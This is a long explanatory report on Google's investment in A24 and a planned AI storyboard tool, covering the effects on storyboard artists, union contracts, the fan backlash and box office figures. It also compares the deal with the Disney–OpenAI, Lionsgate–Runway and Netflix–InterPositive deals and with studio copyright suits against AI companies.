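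Better pay figures still wouldn't isolate the effect of AI, because the number of films in production also changes from year to year. A useful study would follow the same artists over several years and record how many weeks they worked, how many productions they worked on, and whether each director had used AI before hiring them.

The available evidence is mostly personal accounts. A short documentary released in June 2026 draws on a survey of more than 2,000 American arts graduates, according to Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026). In the film, one artist recalls a client who asked her to recreate an AI-generated picture in her own style. Another was told to "get over it" when she hesitated to use AI. A motion graphics designer was certain he would lose his job.

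These accounts come from people in many kinds of art, and the designer expected to lose a job but had not yet lost one. The request to copy an AI picture is the most relevant to storyboarding. The artist still got paid work, but the client had already chosen the composition. A storyboard artist who receives finished-looking panels from a director could be in the same position.

It is also unclear how much work AI was saving by mid-2026. The director Ron Howard said at a festival run by the AI company Runway that he had expected many efficiencies but couldn't say he had "seen it yet in my world", according to *Ron Howard Thinks Audiences Will Decide Whether AI Films Succeed*. Howard had no obvious reason to play down the technology there, but he was speaking only about his own films, and image models have improved since.

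Earlier changes in animation give a better idea of what could happen in the longer term. When studios moved from paper storyboards to digital story reels, which add timing, sound and some movement, they kept hiring storyboard artists but expected more from each one. In an old post, Steve Hulett, The Animation Guild's business representative, wrote that production managers wanted far more drawing, acting and movement than they had fifteen years before. Artists worried about layoffs, but studios complained that they couldn't find enough skilled people.

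IATSE's *Story Artists ask for your Support*, a union campaign page, says character layout and clean-up jobs have almost disappeared, while storyboard artists have taken on writing, timing, 3D software and sound design, often without extra time. The union was campaigning for better pay and had reason to stress the burden, but AI could plausibly change the job in a similar way. Live-action storyboard artists might keep their title but spend their days correcting generated panels, building rough 3D sets and doing some of an illustrator's work.

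### What do the unions' contracts say?

In the United States, the Art Directors Guild covers storyboard artists who work on live-action films, and the Animation Guild covers those who work on animation. Both are local branches of IATSE, the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees, which has more than 170,000 members in the United States and Canada. Older guides such as O'Reilly's *Unions* list a separate branch for live-action illustrators, Local 790, which has since merged into the Art Directors Guild.

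The main contract for Hollywood crews, which IATSE and the studios agreed to in 2024, allows employers to require crew members to use AI, but not to write prompts in a way that displaces another employee under the contract. A producer therefore couldn't order one storyboard artist to generate panels so that the production could dismiss another. However, the rule doesn't guarantee that a film will hire a storyboard artist at all.

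The Animation Guild began its own talks that year after a rally of more than 2,000 people, according to Written By's *WGAW Members Stand Union Strong with TAG*. The resulting contract requires studios to tell artists when a job involves generative AI and lets artists ask to discuss it, but doesn't give them a right to refuse.

Screenwriters have stronger protection than storyboard artists. Since 2023, their contract has barred studios from requiring them to use AI. The writers' and actors' unions negotiated new agreements in 2026, but these cover scripts and performances, so they don't protect storyboard artists.

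### Would these rules limit A24's tool?

The crew contract probably wouldn't stop a director from using the tool. Directors aren't crew members under that contract, and many have always sketched their own shots. The Art Directors Guild said Scorsese was bypassing its members, but its statement didn't accuse him of breaking a contract.

The guild would have a stronger case if an assistant or an A24 Labs engineer made the storyboards for a union film. This could easily happen if directors hand off the technical work. The guild could then argue that this was storyboard artists' work and that the production should hire one of its members. If the production instead asked a storyboard artist to use the tool, the artist would keep union pay and benefits but would have little power to refuse.

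Timing could weaken the rules further, because directors often need storyboards early, sometimes before a production has signed a union contract. A storyboard artist who writes the blog A Goy Named Jew (2011) spent seven or eight months on *Sky Captain and the World of Tomorrow* when it was a small independent production. The film went union nearly a year after the artist left, too late to help the artist join. A24 could let a director try the tool while developing a script and have a full set of panels before the crew contract applied to anyone.

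Voluntary rules may influence A24, but artists can't enforce them as they could a contract. Rushfield (2026) reports in *First Look* that a group of actors, studio executives, people from Silicon Valley and others, convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy, published a framework in August 2026 that favours human-controlled AI. A director could probably satisfy that principle by choosing among generated panels, without hiring an artist.

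IATSE wants crew members to help create AI tools, and by October 2026 it had hired Jillian Arnold, a video engineer, as its first labor and technology intelligence officer, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE’s First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved*. Arnold chaired the union's AI subcommittee in the 2024 talks and will take part in future negotiations. The Hollywood crew and animation contracts expire on 31 July 2027, so the unions can soon ask for stronger terms, such as a right to refuse AI or a requirement to hire an artist whenever a production uses AI-generated storyboards.

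A24 could involve storyboard artists sooner. It has talked about directors shaping the tools, but hasn't said whether any storyboard artists are helping to design this one. Artists could tell the engineers which parts of the job are tedious and which lead to better shots. A24 could also pay them for that advice, and promise to still hire an artist for a minimum number of weeks on films that use the tool.

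## Why did fans and filmmakers object, and how did A24 respond?

Many of A24's most devoted fans turned against the studio within a day of the announcement. Some worried about storyboard artists' jobs or the growth of data centres. Many also felt betrayed because they had thought A24 was different from other film companies. A24 replied that it would rather help design AI tools than leave the work to technology companies.

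### The first week

The news came out on Monday 22 June 2026. Posts such as "There goes A24" and "Why do they keep forcing AI on us" went viral on X, according to Landymore. Dotan quoted another that read "Rest in Peace A24 2012-2026". Den of Geek reported that an artist who expressed "all the love in the world for A24" told the company it was doing fine without Google's money.

Users of the A24 forum on Reddit gathered their complaints in a single long thread. They also posted screenshots showing they had cancelled AAA24, the studio's paid membership (Sundberg and Kim, 2026, *A24 fans respond to Google's $75 million investment*). Kotaku saw several such posts in the first 24 hours.

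Someone also started a petition on 22 June, *End A24's partnership with Google to Develop AI tools* (2026). It had 397 signatures by early August.

On the day of the announcement, A24 told its followers on X to expect the trailer for Jesse Eisenberg's *The Debut* the next day, according to Dark Horizons. The film is about a housewife who gets a tiny part in a community theatre and will do anything to protect its "artistic integrity", according to the synopsis in The Numbers' *The Debut (2026)*. WIRED's *A24 Knows You're Mad About the Google AI Collab* reports that when the trailer arrived, fans filled the comments with tombstones and promises to pirate the film. One called it ironic that *The Debut* was coming out while A24 was "ending itself with ai".

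By Friday 26 June, A24's spokesperson Sophia Shin had replied to the critics through WIRED.

### How many members left?

AAA24 began in April 2022 at $5 a month. *A24's members' club grows up* (Sundberg, 2025) reported that members got the studio's magazine and a place on its "Close Friends" list on Instagram, where A24 announced secret giveaways. FutureParty's *A24 Makes Movie Tickets a Membership Perk* reported that A24 later offered a ticket to each of its new films on opening weekend for another $5 a month.

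A24 doesn't appear to have published how many members it has or how many cancelled. Screenshots of cancellations can't show how many members left, because most people who leave a membership scheme probably don't post about it, and someone who cancelled in June could have rejoined in July.

The direct cost of membership cancellations was probably small. If 10,000 people paying $10 a month had left, A24 would have lost $1.2 million a year in fees but saved the cost of their tickets and magazines. Lost fees would reach $75 million a year only if 625,000 such members left. But members are worth more to A24 than their fees, since they are the most likely to buy its merchandise and persuade friends to see an unfamiliar film.

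### What Kane Parsons said about AI

Many fans quoted Kane Parsons, the director of *Backrooms*, who had condemned generative AI in an interview with The Australian published earlier in June, before A24 announced the deal. Far Out's *‘Backrooms’ director Kane Parsons joins anti-AI leagues* reported that Parsons said he was "in the same boat as most well-adjusted people" and would probably make generative AI disappear forever if he could. He said he got no creative enjoyment from the tools and that using them "defeats the purpose entirely for me".

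Some reports changed his meaning slightly. According to TheWrap, Parsons called generative AI "a symptom of broader cultural and economic rot". Salon shortened this to "cultural rot", and Jung wrote in *Can AI and cinema learn to coexist?* that Parsons had denounced AI as a form of creative rot. Parsons's use of "symptom" suggests he was also criticising the culture and economy that produced the technology.

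Boardroom reported that Kane Parsons considers AI "genuinely harmful" to creativity. But in the quotation in Niche Gamer's *Backrooms director Kane Parsons rejects gen AI in new comments*, he refers to "so many genuinely harmful consequences already happening", without limiting them to creative work. Niche Gamer guessed that he meant effects such as polluted drinking water near data centres.

Parsons also accepted that AI might speed up some visual-effects work, according to a summary of Dunn's *Backrooms Director Kane Parsons Says Generative AI 'Defeats the Purpose' of Filmmaking*. Since he already saw a possible use for the tools, a better storyboard tool wouldn't necessarily change his mind.

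He doesn't appear to have commented on the Google deal since. No other A24 director appears to have publicly praised or attacked it, unless Adam Wingard's "next question" at Comic-Con counts. Justine Bateman warned A24's directors that the deal put their films at risk, but she wasn't speaking on their behalf. Their silence is hard to interpret because A24 may be paying for their next films, which would give directors who disliked the deal a good reason to complain in private. Those who liked it may have kept quiet because they had just seen how fans treated Martin Scorsese.

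### Why fans were ready to distrust A24

A24 had already annoyed its fans with AI. In 2024 it advertised Alex Garland's *Civil War* with AI-generated posters of scenes that never appear in the film, as Jung noted, so people could object to them as misleading advertising as well as AI art. Kotaku said the posters "should have been our first warning" and expressed amazement that A24's executives hadn't learned from the reaction.

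The next dispute was over *The Brutalist*, Brady Corbet's film about a Hungarian architect. The filmmakers had used AI to refine Adrien Brody's Hungarian accent, which caused a backlash while the film was competing for ten Academy Awards. Brody still won best actor. The A.V. Club cited the film as an example of A24 dabbling in AI, but A24 bought the American rights after the Venice premiere, so it probably had no part in the decision to use AI. A24 had more responsibility for the *Civil War* posters, which were part of its own marketing.

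According to Jung, the filmmakers in both cases said that people had made all the artistic decisions. A24 used much the same defence in 2026. Scott Belsky's plans for A24 Labs had also angered many fans the previous autumn.

*Backrooms*, A24's biggest hit, made the deal look worse to some fans, who saw the film as proof that the studio didn't need Google. According to WIRED, some viewers took its maze of rooms, a mindless copy of the real world, as a criticism of generative AI. The film's publicity had also celebrated Blender, the free program Parsons used. A writer quoted by Den of Geek found it "just insane" that A24 could promote a tool anyone can use and then decide to push AI.

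### How well did A24 answer the objections?

Shin mainly argued that artists should have a voice in shaping AI tools "rather than having tools handed to them". She said A24 would "rather have a seat at the table than on the sidelines", and that it didn't take its relationship with its audience for granted. Jung reported that A24 later added that the deal didn't oblige it to make any films or pursue particular AI projects.

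Some critics think that art loses its value when a machine makes it. Kotaku compared the deal to the television painter Bob Ross asking ChatGPT for a picture of a rainbow. Shin partly agreed, saying A24 wasn't fond of the generative AI in current Hollywood films, according to Shopifreaks. The studio told WIRED that it wanted to help with "pain points in workflows behind the scenes", according to No Film School.

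That should reassure people who mainly object to seeing generated images in a cinema, but it is a weaker answer to Parsons, who objects to what AI does to the experience of making a film. For a director like him, planning the rooms is part of the creative work, even though the audience never sees the plans. A24's best answer to him is that nobody has to use the tools.

The complaint about betrayal concerns the image A24 sells. The film critic Esther Rosenfield told WIRED that the studio sells "the feeling of being very hip", much as Disney sells nostalgia. People who wear A24 merchandise have paid partly to be associated with the studio, and a deal with one of the world's largest technology companies makes that association less attractive. Shin couldn't restore that appeal by saying that A24 valued its audience.

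Boardroom also rejected Shin's framing of the choice as one between a seat at the table and the sidelines. It argued that a studio that publicly refused AI would be "on the field, defending cinema and filmmakers", with devoted fans on its side. A refusal could have helped A24 attract directors who want nothing to do with AI, though Shin is probably right that Google would have built filmmaking tools anyway.

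The "seat at the table" argument is also a better reason for A24 to join the research than to take Google's money, since filmmakers helped shape Flow without taking an investment from Google. A24 may have needed cash or wanted a stronger commitment from Google, but Shin gave neither reason in the statement.

Other fans complained that A24 was giving a "prestigious stamp of approval" to models that developers had trained on artists' work without permission, according to No Film School. A24's assurances don't address this complaint, because keeping Google out of the studio's library protects A24's own films but not the work of an illustrator whose pictures may already be in a model's training data. A24 could have responded by asking Google to use only licensed material in the tools they build together, but it has not announced any such condition.

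The A.V. Club wrote that filmmakers who don't want to use the tools "didn't get a vote". Shin offered artists a say in how the tools would work, which is much less than a say in whether A24 should build them.

The petition's author objected that AI would undermine artists' employment even if studios used it only for "things like storyboarding". Boardroom argued this more broadly, citing a survey of 300 people in the entertainment industry that The Hollywood Reporter had covered two years earlier. Three-quarters of them said AI had helped their companies cut, reduce or combine jobs. The study estimated that AI would adversely affect nearly 204,000 positions over the following three years and named concept artists among the workers most at risk.

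Those figures are a reason to worry, but they don't show that 204,000 people would lose their jobs, because a position can be "affected" when its hours or duties change. Boardroom cited the forecast after most of the three years had passed and didn't compare the estimate with what had happened. Still, Shin's reply was weakest on jobs. She made no promise about hiring, and an artist who has a say in designing a tool can later lose weeks of work to it.

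She doesn't appear to have responded to the petition's other complaint, that the deal would contribute to the growth of data centres. A24 releases about 20 films a year, and generating storyboards for all of them would take a tiny part of Google's computing. Training new models for filmmakers and selling the finished tools to the whole industry would each take more. The complaint is therefore a much better argument against Google's overall plans than against A24's storyboards.

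### Who defended the deal?

Dotan called the announcement "fairly innocuous" and the reaction to it "understandable but misplaced". His sources claimed that artists had pushed for the tools. If any of those artists said so publicly, that would be a good reply to the complaint that filmmakers had no say.

Brian Welk of IndieWire welcomed the deal, arguing in a passage Boardroom quoted that if A24 could shape the tools and get them early for the people it works with, "all the better for it". nss magazine similarly wrote that A24 was helping to build custom tools instead of buying "ready-made black boxes", and rejected the idea that human creativity in cinema was ending.

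The strongest argument for the partnership is that filmmakers could help fix problems with the tools. A general image generator won't necessarily do what a director needs, and the published studies of storyboard tools found problems such as props that changed between shots. The argument would be more convincing if the companies had said who would own the results.

A No Film School writer thought the "seat at the table" argument was a good one and hoped cheaper production would lead to more films and more opportunities. But the writer warned that crews nearly always get fewer paid hours when production costs fall. Both could happen, and the new opportunities might not go to the people who lost hours.

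Salon didn't defend the deal, but it had little sympathy for fans who felt betrayed. Its writer had grown up loving films from Miramax, which Harvey Weinstein co-founded, and had learned that "no film studio is their ally". In the writer's view, fans who confuse A24 with the films it finances were always going to be disappointed, because a studio puts its profits first. This warning about brand loyalty is sensible, but it doesn't give fans a reason to keep paying for a membership.

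Teddy Kim, a former screenwriter who covered the dispute for Sundberg and Kim's newsletter, was surprised by the backlash because Disney and Netflix had already made similar deals. Kim's explanation was that A24's hardcore fans are the people most hostile to AI. This is plausible, since few people choose Netflix for its principles.

Filmmakers disagree about AI. James Cameron had joined the board of Stability AI, which makes image models, and Peter Jackson had argued that AI was fundamentally no different from computer-generated imagery, according to Jung. Their support doesn't resolve the objections about jobs or consent, but it shows that A24's critics don't speak for all directors.

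### Did the protest reach beyond committed fans?

Pew's findings on young adults show that distrust of AI extends well beyond A24's fans. But there is little sign that many people decided to avoid the studio's films.

The petition collected only 397 signatures in six weeks, fewer than a campaign with wide support normally would. Even if every ticket had cost $20, *Backrooms* would have sold about four million in North America in its first three days, or roughly 10,000 for each signature. The comparison is crude, because most of the audience probably never saw the petition.

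Ticket sales are better evidence of whether fans boycotted A24. The company released *The Invite* on 26 June, four days after the announcement. The film took $379,104 from seven cinemas in its opening weekend, or about $54,000 per cinema, according to The Numbers' *The Invite (2026)*. Limited releases usually open in large cities with many keen filmgoers, so a serious boycott by committed fans should have noticeably reduced those sales.

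A24 then expanded the film to more than 2,000 cinemas. The table compares it with two films A24 released before the deal, using figures from The Numbers' *undertone (2026)* and *The Drama (2026)*. The last column divides each film's total by its biggest weekend, so a higher number means people kept coming for longer.

| Film | First US release in 2026 | Most cinemas at once | North American total | Total ÷ biggest weekend |
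|---|---|---|---|---|
| *undertone* | 13 March | 2,570 | $19.9 million | 2.13 |
| *The Drama* | 3 April | 3,151 | $48.1 million | 3.34 |
| *The Invite* | 26 June | 2,110 | $26.1 million | 4.40 |

*The Invite* earned more than one of the earlier films and less than the other, and its earnings held up better than either's. Its limited initial release probably helped a little, since the early weeks added to the total before the biggest weekend. A large boycott is unlikely, but the three films had different casts, stories and marketing, so nobody can tell whether *The Invite* would have earned slightly more without the deal.

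These figures don't show how many members left AAA24. When A24 added free tickets to the membership, it didn't expect them to have much effect on opening weekends, FutureParty reported. Thousands of members could therefore have left without noticeably affecting the box office.

The protest doesn't appear to have changed the deal. Den of Geek predicted in June that A24 was unlikely to reverse it, and neither company had announced any change by early December.

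Some fans promised to pirate *The Debut*, a musical drama about community theatre, but it has not been released yet. It opens in a limited American release on 11 December 2026, according to The Numbers. If it does badly, it will be hard to tell whether people stayed away because of Google or because the film didn't interest them.

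## How does the deal compare with other deals between technology companies and studios?

Disney and Netflix made generative AI deals before A24 did. Disney planned to invest in an AI company and Netflix bought one, whereas in A24's deal the technology company, Google, invested in the studio.

### Disney and OpenAI

In December 2025 Disney announced a plan to let people make short videos of its characters with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The three-year licence would have covered more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, along with their costumes, vehicles and settings, according to Disney. It excluded actors' faces and voices, so Luke Skywalker, for example, would have appeared only in animated or illustrated form. Disney+ would have streamed a selection of the videos.

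Disney also planned to buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares and to become a large customer, using OpenAI's models to build new features for Disney+ and giving ChatGPT to its employees. In return for the characters, OpenAI would have given Disney warrants, rights to buy more shares later at a set price, but no cash licence fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney would therefore have supplied both the characters and the cash, and its return would have depended largely on OpenAI's share price.

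Disney never paid the $1 billion, and the companies never finalised the deal, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2026). In their December announcement, the companies said they still had to negotiate final agreements and get their boards' approval. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it would close Sora, six months after launching it as a separate app. The closure reportedly took Disney by surprise (Hughes Hubbard, 2026).

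OpenAI said it wanted to move staff and computing to other work, such as coding products and robotics, according to Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership*. Sora was also expensive to run. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of $15 million a day. At that rate, Disney's $1 billion investment would have covered about 67 days.

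### Lionsgate and Runway

Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, made its first agreement with Runway, which makes AI video models, in September 2024. Investors had valued Runway at $1.5 billion the year before, according to Fortune (2024). Runway agreed to fine-tune its model on Lionsgate's library of more than 20,000 film and television titles, and only Lionsgate could use the resulting version.

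The studio wanted the custom model for storyboards, editing and special effects, and one executive hoped it would save "millions and millions of dollars", according to the newsletter article *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*. The companies didn't disclose who was paying whom, or how much.

A year later, the plan was in trouble. TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate's Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* quoted someone familiar with the project as saying that Lionsgate's catalogue was "too small to create a model", and that even Disney's would be too small. A film needs thousands of different kinds of shots, and a model needs enough examples to get the anatomy, movement and lighting right in each. The model also raised legal questions, because owning a John Wick film doesn't necessarily give Lionsgate the right to generate new pictures of Keanu Reeves.

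Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, boasted that he could use AI to turn one of the studio's action franchises into an anime film in three hours. A law professor told TheWrap that a film made by prompting AI in this way would have a "Swiss cheese copyright", which would protect the original story but not the parts the AI made.

Lionsgate's experience suggests Google gave up little when it agreed not to use A24's library. If Lionsgate's 20,000 titles are too few to make a good general video model, A24's much smaller catalogue would hardly improve Veo. TheWrap reported that Google had trained Veo 3 on the entire archive of YouTube, among other material. A24's films would be much more useful for teaching a finished model to imitate a particular look, as DeepMind did with one artist's paintings for *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. Google's promise matters to A24's directors mainly because it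 makes that imitation harder.

On 11 June 2026, eleven days before the A24 announcement, Lionsgate and Runway expanded their partnership. Lionsgate took an equity stake in Runway, and the companies said they would develop new projects together, starting with a series of short episodes based on films or programmes that Lionsgate owns. Runway (2026) said the studio was using its tools for storyboards, other previsualization and "final-frame production", which means making images that appear in the finished film.

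Lionsgate didn't pay cash for its shares in Runway, according to a Variety report cited in FutureParty's *Lionsgate Takes Stake In Runway AI*. Runway may have given Lionsgate the shares in exchange for the use of Lionsgate's stories or for the value of having a well-known studio as a customer, but the companies haven't said. According to TheWrap's *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*, they also didn't name the franchises they would use or give a release date for the shorts.

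Claims that studios want AI for creative work rather than to cut costs are a poor guide to how they will use it. Runway's co-founder Cristóbal Valenzuela said the studios most serious about AI see it as "a creative resource, not a cost-cutting tool", and Scott Belsky says nearly the same about A24. But Lionsgate had hoped to save millions with Runway's model, and Valenzuela went on to promise more stories "faster".

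Lionsgate also faces stock-market pressure that A24 doesn't. In August 2026 the investment firm Anson Funds urged the studio to adapt to AI or sell itself (Bryant, 2026, *Lionsgate Activist Investor Urges Studio to Embrace AI or Sell Itself*). Anson said Lionsgate's share price fell whenever a new AI video model came out (Dina, 2026, *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser*). A24 is a private company with no daily share price, although its investors can still push for changes out of public view.

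### Netflix and InterPositive

Netflix announced on 5 March 2026 that it had bought InterPositive, an AI company that the actor and director Ben Affleck had founded four years earlier. All of InterPositive's roughly dozen employees joined Netflix, and Affleck became a senior adviser.

Netflix didn't disclose the price of InterPositive. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s AI* (2026) reported that it could reach $600 million, according to unnamed sources. The initial cash payment was smaller, and the owners will get the rest only if InterPositive meets performance targets. The maximum is eight times what Google reportedly invested in A24, though InterPositive has far fewer people and no films.

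InterPositive started with its own footage rather than a studio's library. Affleck and his team filmed the training data on a soundstage, where they could control the conditions and reproduce the problems of a real shoot. According to Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, their first model learned to handle missing shots, incorrect lighting and background changes. Affleck said the models focus on filmmaking techniques "rather than performances".

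The software Netflix acquired with Ben Affleck's AI company is for postproduction, the work on a film after shooting. It can adjust colours, add effects and reframe shots, but it isn't for creating a film from scratch, according to Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026). TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup* reported that the software uses a model for each production, trained on the dailies, the unedited footage from each day's filming.

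Suppose the editor of the kitchen scene with Dan and Ruth found that nobody had filmed the key on the table. A storyboard tool could have warned the director before the shoot. InterPositive's software might be able to help afterwards, by learning the look of the table, light and lens from the other shots and generating the missing close-up. The crew wouldn't have to go back to the kitchen, but the audience would see an AI-generated shot.

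Filming new training data also partly addresses one complaint about A24's deal, that Google's models may have been trained on the work of artists who never gave permission. It doesn't fully address the complaint because Netflix didn't say whether InterPositive had built its software on top of another company's model. Still, A24 could ask DeepMind to do something similar for storyboards by paying artists to draw examples to train the tool.

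### How the A24 deal differs

The table shows what each deal involved when the companies announced it, with Lionsgate's two agreements combined.

| Deal | Who pays whom | Library or characters licensed | Who builds the tool | AI output meant for the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and A24, June 2026 | Google invests about $75 million in A24 | Neither, according to press reports | A24 Labs, with help from DeepMind | Not from the storyboard tool; later projects unknown |
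| Disney and OpenAI, December 2025 (ended March 2026) | Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, but paid nothing | More than 200 characters | OpenAI | Yes, in fans' short videos |
| Lionsgate and Runway, September 2024 and June 2026 | 2024 terms undisclosed; in 2026 Lionsgate received Runway shares without paying cash | The library for a custom model, then existing stories for a series | Runway | Yes |
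| Netflix and InterPositive, March 2026 | Netflix pays up to $600 million for the whole company | Neither; InterPositive filmed its own training data | InterPositive, now part of Netflix | Yes, in repaired or altered shots |

A24 agreed to give up less of its existing work than Disney or Lionsgate did, and its first tool is the furthest from the finished film. If fans had judged the deals only by these terms, A24's should have been one of the least controversial.

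But A24 may also have less to gain if the technology succeeds. Lionsgate owns shares in Runway, so it will benefit if other studios pay for Runway's software, and Netflix owns all of InterPositive. Google will gain from its investment if A24 becomes more valuable, but A24 has no known share in the profits from the tools it helps to improve.

The earlier deals also show two ways A24's could fail. OpenAI ended Disney's plans by closing one product. DeepMind could also lose interest in filmmaking, and A24 Labs would then need another supplier, which the non-exclusive agreement allows. Lionsgate's custom model wasn't good enough for what the studio wanted. A24 is attempting something easier, since a storyboard panel can be useful even if the lighting is wrong or a hand looks odd.

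Google has since joined a more ambitious project with the streaming service Lionsgate Play, which announced *Eklavya* in November 2026. The eight-part series is based on a story from the Indian epic *Mahabharata*. An AI-generated actor called Yug R.Ai will play the lead, and Google Cloud will supply AI technology, according to the Russian site Фильм Про's *Lionsgate Play взяла ИИ-актёра на главную роль в сериале*. The series is the first project in a long-term collaboration between the two companies and is due to premiere in 2027. AlloCiné's *Ce géant du cinéma confie le rôle principal de sa prochaine série* (2026) described it as made entirely with AI, although it has a human director, Vibhu Puri.

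Google Cloud and DeepMind are separate parts of Google, and nothing in the *Eklavya* deal commits A24 to using AI actors. But the series shows that the limits A24 describes come from A24 rather than from Google, since Google is willing to help one partner keep AI behind the scenes as a storyboard tool and help another use it to replace the lead actor.

### How can studios sue some AI companies and work with others?

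When Disney announced its plan with OpenAI, it was suing two AI companies that had never asked for a licence. Disney could do both because a copyright owner can let one company use a character and refuse another, as Disney has always done with toy makers. With OpenAI, it could also set conditions, such as keeping actors' faces out of the videos.

Disney and Universal sued the image generator company Midjourney in June 2025. Warner Bros. filed its own case that September, and the court later combined the two. The studios say Midjourney copied their work to train its models and lets users generate characters such as Darth Vader and Bugs Bunny.

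Midjourney's main defence is fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) quotes a lawyer who said that some copyright owners lost earlier AI cases partly because they couldn't prove harm to their market.

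A licensing deal could help a studio with that problem. If AI companies pay for characters, a studio can argue that Midjourney's unlicensed use deprives it of similar payments. Disney's agreement with OpenAI is weaker evidence for this argument now that the agreement has collapsed, especially since OpenAI had offered warrants instead of a cash fee.

Midjourney has tried to use the studios' interest in AI against them. It says dozens of its users have email addresses from Disney and Universal, and that the studios "cannot have it both ways", according to the Disney fan site AllEars. This is a weak argument by itself, because an employee who tries an image generator hasn't given anyone permission to train on *Star Wars*. Midjourney would have a stronger argument if it could show that the studios had trained their own models on other people's work without permission, which it says would be evidence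 that the industry regards the practice as fair.

In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests, according to *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* (Atkins, 2026). Midjourney asked the court to review that decision two weeks later. A24 isn't involved in the case, but if it ever sued an AI company over its films, the defendant could make the same argument by pointing out that A24 had worked with Google, which says it trains its AI on public data from the web.

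The studios won access to much more information from Midjourney on 29 September 2026, when the magistrate judge approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to copy its training data to storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train five versions of its image model, and its video model's data. A named person must also swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

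The comics site Graphic Policy reported that the court also sent the two sides to private mediation, with a deadline of 19 August. The case evidently hadn't settled by the end of September, when the lawyers were still arranging the transfer of data.

As of mid-October, the judge had not decided whether to dismiss one of the studios' claims, that Midjourney is responsible for its users' infringement. Midjourney relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited the liability of internet providers. The studios answer that the ruling doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge doesn't appear to have ruled on fair use.

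The same three studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI, in September 2025. MiniMax had marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used AI-generated pictures of the studios' characters in its advertisements. It continued after the studios wrote to complain, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026).

In May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the studios' case against MiniMax. MiniMax had argued that an American court had no authority over it, but the judge found that its application for an American trademark was enough of a connection for the case to continue. He also found that the studios had plausibly accused MiniMax of "widespread, intentional acts" of infringement, as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). The studios still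 have to prove their accusations, because at this stage a judge only decides whether they would amount to infringement if true. No later ruling appears to be public.

In December 2025, the month of its OpenAI announcement, Disney also sent Google a letter alleging that Veo, Gemini and other Google models infringed its copyrights. Disney demanded that Google stop the copying, prevent its models from producing Disney characters, and identify which Disney works it had used for training, according to TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement*. Google removed the videos Disney had complained about and said the two companies would keep talking, according to HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist Claiming AI Copyright*.

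Six months later, A24 announced its partnership with Google. A24 hasn't taken a public position on Disney's complaint, and the partnership doesn't require it to. But if a court found that Google had trained Veo illegally, Google might have to change or withdraw the model, and A24 Labs might have to rebuild any tool that depended on it.

### What kinds of influence do technology companies have over film?

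A technology company has the most influence over a studio when it owns it. Amazon bought MGM in 2022 for about $8.5 billion, more than 110 times what Google reportedly put into A24. Amazon can approve or reject MGM's films, set their budgets, decide how to release them and replace the studio's executives. It also owns many of MGM's older films. In 2025 Amazon took creative control of the James Bond series from the family that had run it for decades. An owner can also drop a film for reasons unrelated to its quality, as critics suspect Amazon did with its film about OpenAI's Sam Altman.

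Apple pays for films and programmes for its own streaming service and didn't buy an established studio, so its influence comes from choosing what to finance and on what terms. A24 signed a multi-year deal of this kind with Apple in 2018, which led to Sofia Coppola's *On the Rocks* and Joel Coen's *The Tragedy of Macbeth*. Apple had more direct power over whether those films got made than Google has over A24's films now, but that power didn't extend to the rest of the studio's work. Producers could also take projects that Apple rejected to someone else.

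Netflix finances films, shows them on its own service and, since buying InterPositive, owns some of the software for finishing them. A director who refused to use that software would be turning down a tool owned by the company paying for the film. Netflix says artists will stay in control, but A24's directors can probably refuse Google's tools more easily than Netflix's directors can refuse Netflix's, since Google doesn't approve the budgets of A24's films.

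A company that only supplies tools can't reject a script, but it can make some films easier to plan than others. Companies that sell image models usually block them from generating certain kinds of violence and nudity. If a scene needs a severed head, a storyboard artist will draw one, but a model with strict limits may produce a tamer image or none at all. This could be a nuisance for A24, which is known for horror. A24 could ask DeepMind for looser limits, but nobody has said whether it did. A supplier can also raise its prices or change a model during a production.

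Tools can influence many films at once, because a supplier can sell the same software to every studio. The director and audience of one film might not notice that a model tends to suggest the same few camera angles, but the effect could show across hundreds of films. Google is better placed than most suppliers to have this influence, since it already has Flow, an AI filmmaking tool, and owns YouTube, where many young filmmakers start.

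A minority shareholder normally can't choose a company's films. It can influence them only through a board seat, which Google isn't known to have at A24, or through executives' reluctance to upset it.

Google owns a small stake in A24 and supplies it with research and tools. The tools probably give Google more influence than the stake does, because a director may use them every day while planning a film. That influence is limited for now because A24 can use other suppliers and its directors can refuse the tools. Google's position would become more like Amazon's if it bought enough shares to choose A24's management, or more like Apple's if it started paying for individual films. Neither Google nor A24 has announced plans for either change.
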